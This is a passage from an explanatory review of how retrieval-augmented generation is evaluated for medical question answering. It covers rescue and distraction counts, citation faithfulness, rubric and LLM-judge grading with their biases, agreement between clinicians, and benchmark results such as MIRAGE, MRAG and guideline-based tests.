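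*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claim checking, offers a better way to report such a change. A rescue is a question that the model gets wrong alone and right with retrieval, and a distraction is the reverse. The rescue rate minus the distraction rate is the net retrieval improvement. A net loss of 12 answers could mean 1 rescue and 13 distractions, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002), or 30 rescues and 42 distractions, which would not be unusual (p = 0.2). Kim and colleagues report neither these counts nor a significance test for the changes in factuality and completeness.

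The paper also reports that GPT-4o's completeness fell by about 8 points on patient questions and 3 on exam questions. Both of the overall falls it reports for GPT-4o, 0.4 and 2.5 points, are too small to be an average of those numbers. Llama's overall fall of 5.4 points fits them better, so the text may name the wrong model.

**Agreement between experts.** Two experts independently judged a sample of the items at each stage. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.76 for the relevance of passages, 0.93 for matching references to passages and 0.74 for completeness, but only 0.51 for factuality. Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are still reliable because the same expert graded all four answers to a question. This removes differences in strictness between experts but not inconsistency in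 one expert's own grading, which matters when the result depends on 12 answers.

The experts graded only answers based on 16 passages, a number chosen to keep their workload manageable. Many systems use about five. A shorter list would contain less distracting text but would not be much more relevant. The top-ranked passage was relevant for 37% of patient questions and 18% of exam questions, or about 28% overall, compared with 22% of all the top 16 passages.

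**The corpus.** Wikipedia supplied more than half of the roughly 55 million passages, and guidelines only about 1%. That probably explains the comic-book answer, and few hospitals would build a clinical tool on such a corpus. A small, carefully chosen corpus can give very different results. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) used 59 questions about 11 US guidelines on preventive care. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the Yale-led study, answered 35% correctly without retrieval and 71% with it.

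The choice of retriever also mattered there. MedCPT returned the answer in its top three passages for 31% of the questions, compared with 41% for BM25 and 58% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Kim and colleagues tried BM25 and a smaller Qwen3 model on their exam questions and found that no retriever was consistently best, though exam accuracy measures retrieval only indirectly.

Leaving Wikipedia out of the corpus does not guarantee that retrieval will help. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues searched PubMed, textbooks and two collections of online health questions, retrieval usually changed scores by only 1 or 2 points. They blame the models' weak use of evidence, since changing the retriever or the corpus made little difference. But final scores can't establish this, because the pattern would be the same if all the retrievers missed the passages that mattered.

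*MAM-AI* (2026), on a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gives better evidence that the problem can lie after the search. Its corpus held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries, yet adding retrieved text did not improve the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.01 with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 with a 33-billion-parameter one. The larger model could probably have answered most questions without the passages, so they mainly added distractions. Some of the open-ended questions also went beyond what the guidelines cover.

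GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer, stronger models seem to use evidence better. In *When Cases Get Rare*, GPT-5.2 with five retrieved case reports outscored specialised medical models that were given the correct report directly. Stronger models also contain more knowledge, so retrieval can add less.

Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *CLEAR*, found that pattern on ten tests with o3-mini and Qwen-3.5-9B. Chen was also the senior author of the Yale-led study. CLEAR, which is unrelated to the system of the same name for searching clinical notes, produces separate answers from the model's memory, a local corpus and a web search, then compares the evidence and searches again if a conflict remains. With Qwen, it beat the best alternative by 11.3 points on one test and 13.7 on another. Extra retrieval did not consistently help where the model was already strong.

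Builders should therefore not assume that retrieval improves answers, or that the losses in the Yale-led study will recur with a better corpus and a newer model. They can check both assumptions for their own system by running its test questions with and without retrieval and counting rescues and distractions.

### Correct answers without evidence

That comparison still leaves out correct answers that don't rest on the retrieved passages. Sivakumar and colleagues designed RAG-X to find them. It applies two tests to each question:

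1. Did the search find the answer? Software looks for the reference answer in the retrieved passages, first as an exact match, then by shared words, then by similarity of meaning.
2. Does the response keep to the passages? An LLM judge gives it a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as yes.

The two tests sort the questions into four groups. The table shows the results for the best system on the 59 guideline questions.

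| Search found the answer? | Response keeps to the passages? | RAG-X's name | Questions | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effective use | 29 (49.2%) | None |
| Yes | No | Information blindness | 5 (8.5%) | Change the prompt |
| No | Yes | Hallucination, or lucky guess | 20 (33.9%) | Improve the search |
| No | No | Correct rejection | 5 (8.5%) | None given |

The system answered 42 questions correctly, but the search had found the answer to only 34, so at least 8 correct answers had no supporting passage, according to the software. This is the most useful result, because the average faithfulness score of 0.84 looks reassuring and would not have revealed the problem on its own.

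The name "lucky guess" is misleading, however, because neither test checks whether the response is correct. "Effective use" and "lucky guess" together include 49 questions, but the system answered 42 correctly, so at least 7 of these responses were wrong. Likewise, a response in the "correct rejection" group may be a made-up answer instead of a refusal.

The test for whether the search found the answer can also be wrong. It may miss a passage that gives the answer in different words, which would explain how a response could stay close to passages marked as lacking the answer. It may also accept a passage with the wrong number, since similarity scores barely distinguish an eGFR limit of 30 from one of 45. These possible errors and the small sample of 59 questions make the share of unsupported answers uncertain.

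A clinical team can avoid most of these problems by having a person check whether each response is correct, whether the prompt contained the evidence for it, and whether the cited passage supports it. If the model gives the right metformin advice but the prompt contained only the section on doses, the team should record a correct answer and a failed search.

RAG-X also measures wasted space in the prompt. In the same system, the top two passages overlapped for 22% of the questions, and the second passage was the only source of the answer for 6.8%. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest a reranker that favours passages with new information.

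### Tracing a wrong answer to its stage

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) lists common faults, such as a missing document, a passage ranked too low and an answer the model fails to extract from the text. *RAGExplorer* (2026) turns a similar list into an ordered series of checks and assigns each wrong answer one main fault. Checking in pipeline order helps because an early fault often causes the later ones. If the relevant passage never reached the prompt, there is little point in studying how the model used it.

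RAGExplorer counts a search as failed if it finds less than 70% of the evidence sentences. This threshold is too lenient for prescribing rules, where the missing sentence may be the one that distinguishes starting a drug from continuing it. A clinical team should require the search to find all the necessary evidence.

The following procedure adapts these checks to a medical system:

1. Save the question, the search queries, the ranked results, the final prompt, the answer, and the versions of the model and corpus. Run the question several more times to see whether the error is constant.
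2. Have a clinician confirm the expected answer. It may be out of date, or it may apply to another country or to a patient who already takes the drug.
3. Look for the necessary passage in the corpus by its exact wording, and read the stored text. If it is missing, outdated, garbled or cut in the wrong place, the fault is in the documents.
4. Find the passage's rank in the full list of results. If it is too low, search again using the document's own wording. If that works, rewrite the query. If it doesn't, examine the embedding model, the metadata filters and the way the software split the text.
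5. Read the final prompt. If the passage ranked well in the first search but is absent from the prompt, the reranker, a filter or a low k removed it.
6. Give the model only the necessary passages. If the answer is now correct, the other passages distracted it. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the instructions or in the model's reasoning.
7. If the content is right but the answer is too vague, too long or badly formatted, change the instructions.
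8. Repair one fault, then rerun the whole test set and count rescues and distractions. A change that fixes the metformin answer may spoil others.

For example, suppose the system wrongly recommends weighing the benefits and risks of metformin for a patient who has never taken it. Section 2.3 is in the corpus, ranks second and appears in the prompt, so the documents and the search are sound. The model answers correctly when it receives section 2.3 alone, but answers incorrectly again when the team adds a hospital protocol on continuing metformin. The team should try filtering out the protocol or telling the model more clearly to check whether the patient already takes the drug.

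When evidence is missing, the model should decline to answer, and answering anyway is a second fault. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that larger models such as GPT-4o answered well when the retrieved text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. Smaller models often made things up or declined even when the text was sufficient. After repairing a search, the team should therefore still rerun the original prompt, which lacks the necessary passage, with new instructions to see whether the model declines.

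Errors are harder to trace in searches with several steps, where each query depends on earlier results. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) looks for the earliest step that failed and decides whether the evidence was sufficient. If it wasn't, the fault is in the retriever or the search query. Otherwise, it is in the reasoning or the format of the answer.

Reading the log is often not enough to find the step that caused a failure. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) changed a fact in the documents retrieved at a known step, let the agent continue, and tested whether different methods could identify that step. The questions were on general topics. In 51 failed runs with the fault at the second step, an LLM judge that read the log picked the right step 49% of the time. Another method repeated the search at one step using clean documents, kept the other steps fixed and asked for a new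 answer. This method picked the right step 59% of the time, which was not significantly better.

Letting the agent redo everything after the repaired step worked much worse, at 14%, probably because the method tried the earliest step first. Redoing everything after step 1 also removes a fault at step 2, so the fault is wrongly traced to step 1. All these methods had the correct answer, which a team has for its test questions but not for questions from doctors using the system. For a multi-step system, the team should save the results of every step and replace them one at a time, keeping the rest unchanged.

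## Grading answers and checking citations

A team has to find the faulty statement in an answer before it can trace the fault to a stage of the pipeline. A single grade for the whole answer often hides that statement, because an otherwise excellent paragraph can contain one wrong dose. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* therefore argues for checking each claim in a long answer separately.

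### Checking an answer statement by statement

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, describe a procedure that is mostly automatic:

1. The model writes its answer and attaches a short quotation from the source to each claim.
2. Software sets the quotations aside and splits the remaining text into sentences. A language model discards sentences with nothing to check.
3. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the cited section.
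4. An LLM judge reads the question, one sentence and its quotations, and nothing else. It decides whether the quotations support all of the sentence, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

The faithfulness score is the share of statements that pass:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements checked

Suppose the metformin prompt contained only section 2.3 of the label, on kidney function, and the model's answer made five statements:

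| Statement | Supported by section 2.3? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The label advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 | Yes | Yes |
| No patient should start it below 30 | Yes | Yes |
| For a patient already taking it at 30 to 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks | Yes | Yes |
| A patient already taking it should stop below 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Poor kidney function raises the risk of lactic acidosis | No | Yes |

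Faithfulness is 4 / 5 = 0.80, although every statement is true. The model most likely recalled the last one from training.

Deleting the statement would raise faithfulness to 4 / 4 = 1.00 but make the answer worse. The risk of lactic acidosis is one of the three must-have statements from the previous section, so completeness would fall from 2 / 3 to 1 / 3. Reporting faithfulness without completeness therefore rewards short, cautious answers. It would be better to keep the statement and retrieve the label's warning as well.

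The faithfulness score also depends on how the software splits the text. If the model had joined the first and last statements with "because", there would be four sentences, one of them only partly supported. The score would be 0.75 if only full support counts and 1.00 if partial support is enough. Two systems' scores are comparable only if both were calculated by the same rule.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. The outdated metformin label from 2015 would pass the first two checks but fail the third.

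### How often citations fail

Early studies mostly checked whether the sources a model cited existed. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024) put 100 patients' questions about eye disease to GPT-3.5 and looked up the references it gave. In the retrieval version, the model received ten documents from a collection of about 70,000.

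| References | Without retrieval (252) | With retrieval (277) |
|---|---|---|
| Real and correct | 20.6% | 54.5% |
| Real, with minor errors | 34.1% | 26.7% |
| Invented | 45.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-3.5 still made up some references because it could cite anything, and only 173 of its 277 references came from the documents it had received. Ten doctors and medical students then rated answers to 30 of the questions without knowing which version had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, retrieval raised the evidence score from 1.85 to 2.49 but lowered the accuracy score from 3.52 to 3.23. The model is long obsolete, and software can now reject any reference that was not in the prompt.

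SourceCheckup (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the sources a model cites support its answers to medical questions. It collects the cited web sources, and an LLM judge compares them with the model's statements. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, half or more of the responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. Some of these responses came from models that used retrieval and gave working links.

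Zhang and colleagues' own test covers newer models. They gave 14 models the same guideline sections for each of 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, and asked for a word-for-word quotation after every claim. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support found anywhere in the sections supplied |
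|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the stronger models' failures were details that the quotation didn't contain. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting date. The last column shows that the evidence was usually elsewhere in the text the model had read, so these are mainly failures of quoting. The doctor still has to open the guideline to check the claim. Telling models in the prompt to support every point of a sentence improved most of the results.

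Whole answers fail more often than single claims. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer. If each claim independently had a 75.6% chance of being fully supported, about half of the answers would be fully supported. The true share may be higher, because claims that aren't fully supported probably cluster in certain answers.

These are close to best-case results, because a language model wrote the questions from the guidelines and the answers were always there to find. To check the LLM judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

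κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. If they agree on 85% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63. Kappa was 0.85 between the two human raters, and 0.86 and 0.81 between each of them and the LLM judge. An LLM judge seems to be about as consistent as a person at the narrow task of comparing a sentence with a quotation.

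### Ways of grading the whole answer

A faithful answer can still be incomplete, confusing or useless to the person who asked. Researchers grade the whole answer in five main ways.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Clinicians score accuracy, completeness and so on | Which statement caused a low score |
| Written rubric | A grader checks the answer against a list of criteria | Errors that nobody put on the list |
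| Choice between two answers | Clinicians pick the one they prefer | Whether either answer is safe |
| Word overlap | Software counts words shared with a reference answer | Meaning |
| LLM judge | A language model gives the score or preference | Omissions, and faults in its own style of writing |

**Rubrics.** The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets it. A rubric for the metformin question might look like this:

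| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises against starting metformin at an eGFR of 38 | +10 |
| Mentions lactic acidosis | +5 |
| Suggests considering another drug | +5 |
| Applies the rule for patients who already take metformin | −8 |

An answer that meets only the first two criteria earns 15 of 20 points. If it also applies the wrong rule, it earns 7.

Zheng and colleagues object that averaging over criteria gives credit for scattered correct points. Their benchmark has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit until an answer meets ten. Eleven models met 40% to 52% of the criteria but scored only 18% to 33% under this rule. Much of that gap comes from the formula, though, because an answer that meets 15 criteria gets 50% on the simple average and 29% on theirs. Physicians' answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. A long checklist probably gives higher scores to answers that are longer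 than a busy doctor would write or want to read.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases from clinicians' conversations, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores on it. *MDIA* (2026) warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the benchmark. It also found that the reference code kept only the user's last message, although 115 of the 525 cases had a follow-up message that depended on earlier context.

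**Choices between two answers.** Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, let clinicians type their own questions and compare answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. The clinician could prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences. The researchers turned these into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, *a* or *b*, such that

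P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two models have equal strengths, clinicians have a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a difference of 1 raises the stronger model's chance to 73%. The ratings show which model clinicians prefer but don't measure how good either one is.

These questions are more realistic than exam questions, and only about a third asked for medical facts or evidence. But clinicians did not have to verify anything before choosing. Only 153 preferences came with a written reason, and about a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy and a tenth references. Bold text also made an answer significantly more likely to win. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could beat a correct one.

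**Word overlap** can help find copied passages, but it is a poor measure of clinical correctness. Suppose the reference answer is "Starting metformin is not recommended at an eGFR of 38". The dangerous answer "Starting metformin is recommended at an eGFR of 38" shares nine words with it and has an overlap score (F1) of 0.95. The safe answer "Do not begin the drug with kidneys this weak" shares only "not" and scores 0.11.

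### Agreement between clinicians

Clinicians often disagree about the same answer, which limits how precise any grade can be. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of their disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

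Better questions can slightly reduce disagreement between graders. "Can my patient with an eGFR of 38 have metformin?" omits whether the patient already takes it, so two competent graders could expect different answers. The test should either include that fact or require the answer to cover both cases.

Short answers are easier to grade consistently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked answers to flashcard questions as correct or incorrect while seeing the reference answer. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. Agreement on whether a question was difficult was much lower (0.21, on a related measure).

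### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers overnight and works best when it has a reference answer. Philipp and colleagues tested nine judges on 3,800 questions with five answers each. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 between a typical physician and the consensus of the other physicians.

Judges are much worse at noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. On the data where clinicians had marked the omissions, the best judge scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

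Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the judge's was a missing list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A fixed list of required statements, written by clinicians, would at least direct the judge to the right omissions.

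Judges also favour answers that resemble their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinicians' questions and then rank all eight answers to each, without names and in random order. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

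Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If a model ranks its answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is 2. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B (0.32). Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference.

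The main biases and safeguards are:

| Bias | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Own style | Showing the models' names reduced self-preference by only 0.09 places, so style probably matters more than names | Choose judges from other companies' model families |
| Length | An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher | Set a length limit, or adjust the scores for length |
| Position | A judge may favour an answer because of where it stands in the list | Randomise the order, or judge each pair in both orders |
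| Overconfidence | Seven of Philipp and colleagues' nine judges declined to grade at most 0.51% of answers | Send answers on which judges disagree to a clinician |

Longer answers may partly deserve their higher rankings, since they can contain more useful information. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' opinions, so it is unclear how much of the length effect is bias. Several judges can also make the same mistake, so a panel of models still needs to be checked against human judgments.

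### What most studies leave out

In their August 2026 review of 157 studies, Zhao and colleagues show how seldom researchers use these checks.

| Practice | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tested retrieval separately | 47 of 157 | 30% |
| Tested whether evidence supported the answers | 41 of 157 | 26% |
| Tested whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 | 7.6% |
| Tested offline only, outside clinical work | 140 of 157 | 89% |
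| Reported agreement between human raters | 26 of the 94 that used them | 28% |
| Reported a safeguard against judge bias | 15 of the 41 that used LLM judges | 37% |

The figure for citations is the most surprising, because one of the main reasons for using retrieval is to give doctors a source they can check. Without a measure of how well graders agree, readers also can't tell whether a small difference between two systems is larger than the differences between graders.

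### A minimum test plan

A hospital or small company can avoid most of these gaps with one planned comparison:

1. Collect about 210 questions from the intended users that nobody has used to tune the system. Include brand names and values near a threshold, then add at least 20 questions that the corpus can't answer.
2. Before anyone sees an answer, have two clinicians agree on the must-have statements for each question and on what counts as a serious error.
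3. Generate two answers per question with the same model, one with retrieval and one without. Keep the other instructions as similar as possible.
4. Remove the citations and system names, shuffle the answers, and have clinicians grade the content. Visible citations would reveal which answer used retrieval.
5. Use at least three clinicians who know the field. All of them grade the same 50 questions, and kappa on these shows how well they agree. Two clinicians grade each remaining question, and another settles disagreements. Philipp and colleagues divided the work in a similar way.
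6. Check the citations in a separate round, statement by statement, against the exact passages in the prompt.
7. Use an LLM judge for later versions only if it agrees with the clinicians about as well as they agree with each other. Recheck it whenever the judge or the answering model changes.
8. Report faithfulness, completeness and serious errors separately, along with the numbers of rescues and distractions.

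The number of questions depends on how often retrieval changes the result. If *r* is the share of answers that retrieval rescues and *s* is the share that it spoils, the test needs about

n = (1.96 √(r + s) + 1.28 √(r + s − (r − s)²))² / (r − s)²

questions for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 15% rescued and 5% spoiled, n is about 206. With 10% rescued and 5% spoiled, it rises to about 630. Other kinds of grading can need fewer questions. By Ansari and colleagues' calculation, 114 comparisons are enough to detect that graders prefer one system 65% of the time.

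None of these samples is large enough to rule out rare, dangerous mistakes. If clinicians find no serious errors in 210 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, or one answer in 70.

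## What accuracy tests show

Most accuracy tests use multiple-choice questions, because software can mark thousands of them against an answer key. On medical exams, retrieval has usually changed a model's score by only a few percentage points. The large gains come on questions about a particular document, such as one study or one national guideline.

### MedQA and the MIRAGE benchmark

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, combined MedQA with four other tests to make a benchmark called MIRAGE. The same team later built i-MedRAG. MIRAGE has 7,663 questions:

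| Test | Questions | Options | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 4 | US medical licensing exam |
| MMLU, medical part | 1,089 | 4 | Exams |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 4 | Indian medical entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 3 | Research abstracts |
| BioASQ | 618 | 2 | Research literature |

The retriever received only the question, without the answer options, and the prompts contained no solved examples, because a doctor's question comes with neither. PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract that each question is drawn from, but MIRAGE leaves it out, so the system has to find it.

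The team tested six models. Each reasoned step by step, first without retrieved passages and then with 32 from PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks and Wikipedia. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points.

| Model | Average without retrieval | Average with retrieval | Change on the three exams | Change on the two literature tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.4% | 80.0% | −2.2 | +19.6 |
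| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 71.6% | +2.3 | +23.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 61.4% | 69.5% | −0.7 | +21.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2% | 53.4% | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 57.0% | 60.2% | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 52.4% | 52.9% | +0.1 | +1.2 |

Almost all the benefit came from the literature tests. GPT-4 alone scored 39.6% on PubMedQA, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, because the answer often depends on what one particular study found. With retrieval it scored 70.6%. Retrieval was easy on this test because the corpus contained the original abstracts, and the search ranked the right one first about 80% of the time.

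The paper's headline gain of up to 18% is a relative increase for GPT-3.5, equal to 10.9 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that retrieval raised GPT-3.5 and Mixtral to GPT-4's level, which is roughly true of the overall average but not of the exams. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 66.6% with retrieval, while GPT-4 scored 84.0% without it.

The weakest models gained least, possibly because the evidence didn't all fit in their context windows. Thirty-two passages of average length total about 7,000 tokens, but Llama 2 and Meditron accept only 4,096 and PMC-LLaMA only 2,048.

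Searching the wrong corpus lowered accuracy. When GPT-3.5 searched only textbooks or only StatPearls, its BioASQ score fell from 74% to between 56% and 61%, depending on the retriever. BioASQ questions are about research findings that neither source covers.

### The MRAG benchmark

The 2026 benchmark *MRAG* covers more kinds of task, with 14,816 test items from 13 datasets in English and Chinese. Besides multiple-choice questions, it includes extracting facts from text, predicting how drugs and diseases are related, and writing long answers. The system retrieved eight passages per question. These are some of the results on the five tests that MIRAGE also used, without and with retrieval:

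| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5% → 89.3% | 57.2% → 78.3% | 80.2% → 85.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5% → 67.3% | 36.7% → 68.7% | 62.0% → 71.7% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 59.3% → 62.5% | 35.8% → 74.1% | 59.5% → 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.6% → 56.9% | 30.9% → 69.2% | 53.1% → 63.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.1% → 53.6% | 32.6% → 63.5% | 50.9% → 58.8% |

PubMedQA again accounts for most of the gain. On the medical part of MMLU, six of the eight models scored slightly lower with retrieval.

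The researchers also compared Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Retrieval helped larger models slightly more, contrary to the common belief that small models gain most. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at using the retrieved text in their reasoning.

However, some of the scores look doubtful. Llama 3 70B got 54.1% on MedQA without retrieval, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 64.7% in the i-MedRAG tests. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, 15 of the 20 scores are within 0.1 points of MIRAGE's, even though the two benchmarks used different retrievers and numbers of passages. Those two models' results may therefore not independently confirm MIRAGE's.

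GPT-4 judged the long answers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's rating for usefulness from 932 to 1,271, which corresponds to winning about 88% of comparisons against GPT-4o without retrieval, but lowered its rating for readability from 1,180 to 1,082. According to the text, knowledge also improved, but in the table that rating falls from 1,062 to 696. GPT-4 may have been counting errors of knowledge, which would make a lower rating better.

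### Two guideline tests from August 2026

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested five models on a task closer to hospital use. They wrote 50 questions based on the German national guideline on oral cancer. The models answered them with and without five passages from the guideline, under the same system prompt. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer, scored its accuracy from 1 to 5 and noted any hallucination.

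| Model | Gain in accuracy score (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| gpt-oss 120B | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, partly because strong models had less room to improve. On another 25 questions, each checked by two surgeons, the average gain was 1.11 points, and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%.

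This is good evidence that retrieval helps when the guideline contains the answer, but weaker evidence about clinical questions in general, because the test favoured retrieval. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about details such as the official strength of a recommendation, which a model is unlikely to get right without the document. The search also worked well, returning 92% of the reference passages in its top five results.

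Three surgeons also graded the answers and scored those with retrieval higher by a similar amount (0.61). The researchers had removed the citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their expectations may have influenced their grades. The judge graded the same text, so its scores could have the same bias. A preference for longer answers does not explain the higher scores, because answers with retrieval averaged 264 words, compared with 484 without.

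Hallucination rates depend heavily on how the graders counted. In their first round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1% to 10% of the answers that the four open-weight models gave without retrieval. The judge later put the rates for the same models at 26% to 64%. In the second round, the surgeons were much closer to the judge, finding hallucinations in 16.5% of all answers, while the judge found them in 18.2%. The large fall in hallucinations is more credible than any of the starting rates.

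Retrieval did not help in a second test published the same month. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B with and without excerpts from US, European and World Health Organization guidelines on HIV. On 63 open-ended questions, both models scored slightly lower for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge when given the excerpts.

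The questions came from clinicians and licensing exams, and the guidelines often didn't answer them. One question was which cells HIV mainly infects, basic biology that a treatment guideline has little reason to cover. The model sometimes declined to answer and sometimes described the excerpts instead.

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues then left out the questions for which a model's response stated that the excerpts lacked the answer. Llama now did better with retrieval on patient cases but still did worse on basic questions. MedGemma did better with retrieval only on the simpler patient cases. This analysis shows what retrieval can do when the search succeeds, but a real system would also have to handle the excluded questions.

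Whether the documents contain the answer seems to matter more than how difficult the question is. In the first round of the oral cancer study, a GPT-5 system with the guideline had its biggest lead on easy questions, but in the HIV study retrieval made answers to basic questions worse. The likely reason for the difference is that the oral cancer guideline answered the easy questions directly, while the HIV guidelines often didn't address the basic ones.

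### The average over many studies

A 2025 meta-analysis, which Vollmer and colleagues cite, combined studies of retrieval in biomedicine and found an odds ratio of 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 70% accuracy means odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 3.15, or 76% accuracy. The same odds ratio adds less when accuracy is already high:

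| Accuracy without retrieval | With an odds ratio of 1.35 | Range for 1.19 to 1.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 54% to 60% |
| 70% | 76% | 74% to 78% |
| 90% | 92% | 91% to 93% |
| 95% | 96% | 96% to 97% |

These conversions are only a guide, because the pooled studies did not all measure accuracy the same way. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, so the effect of a particular system could easily fall outside it. For example, retrieval lowered scores on HIVMedQA, the benchmark in the HIV study.

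The pooled results may also be biased. In the Almanac study, which is one of those pooled, graders could often guess which system wrote an answer. The oral cancer study suggests that this is hard to prevent even when researchers remove the citations. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a system that outperformed the model without retrieval.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, found a larger difference. Systems with additional tools or training put the right diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. This 17-point gap doesn't show how much retrieval would add to a given model, because the first group mixes retrieval, agents and fine-tuning, and the two groups used different models and patients. Results also varied widely between studies, and chance explains almost none of that variation (I² = 99.6%).

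### Retrieval compared with prompting and fine-tuning

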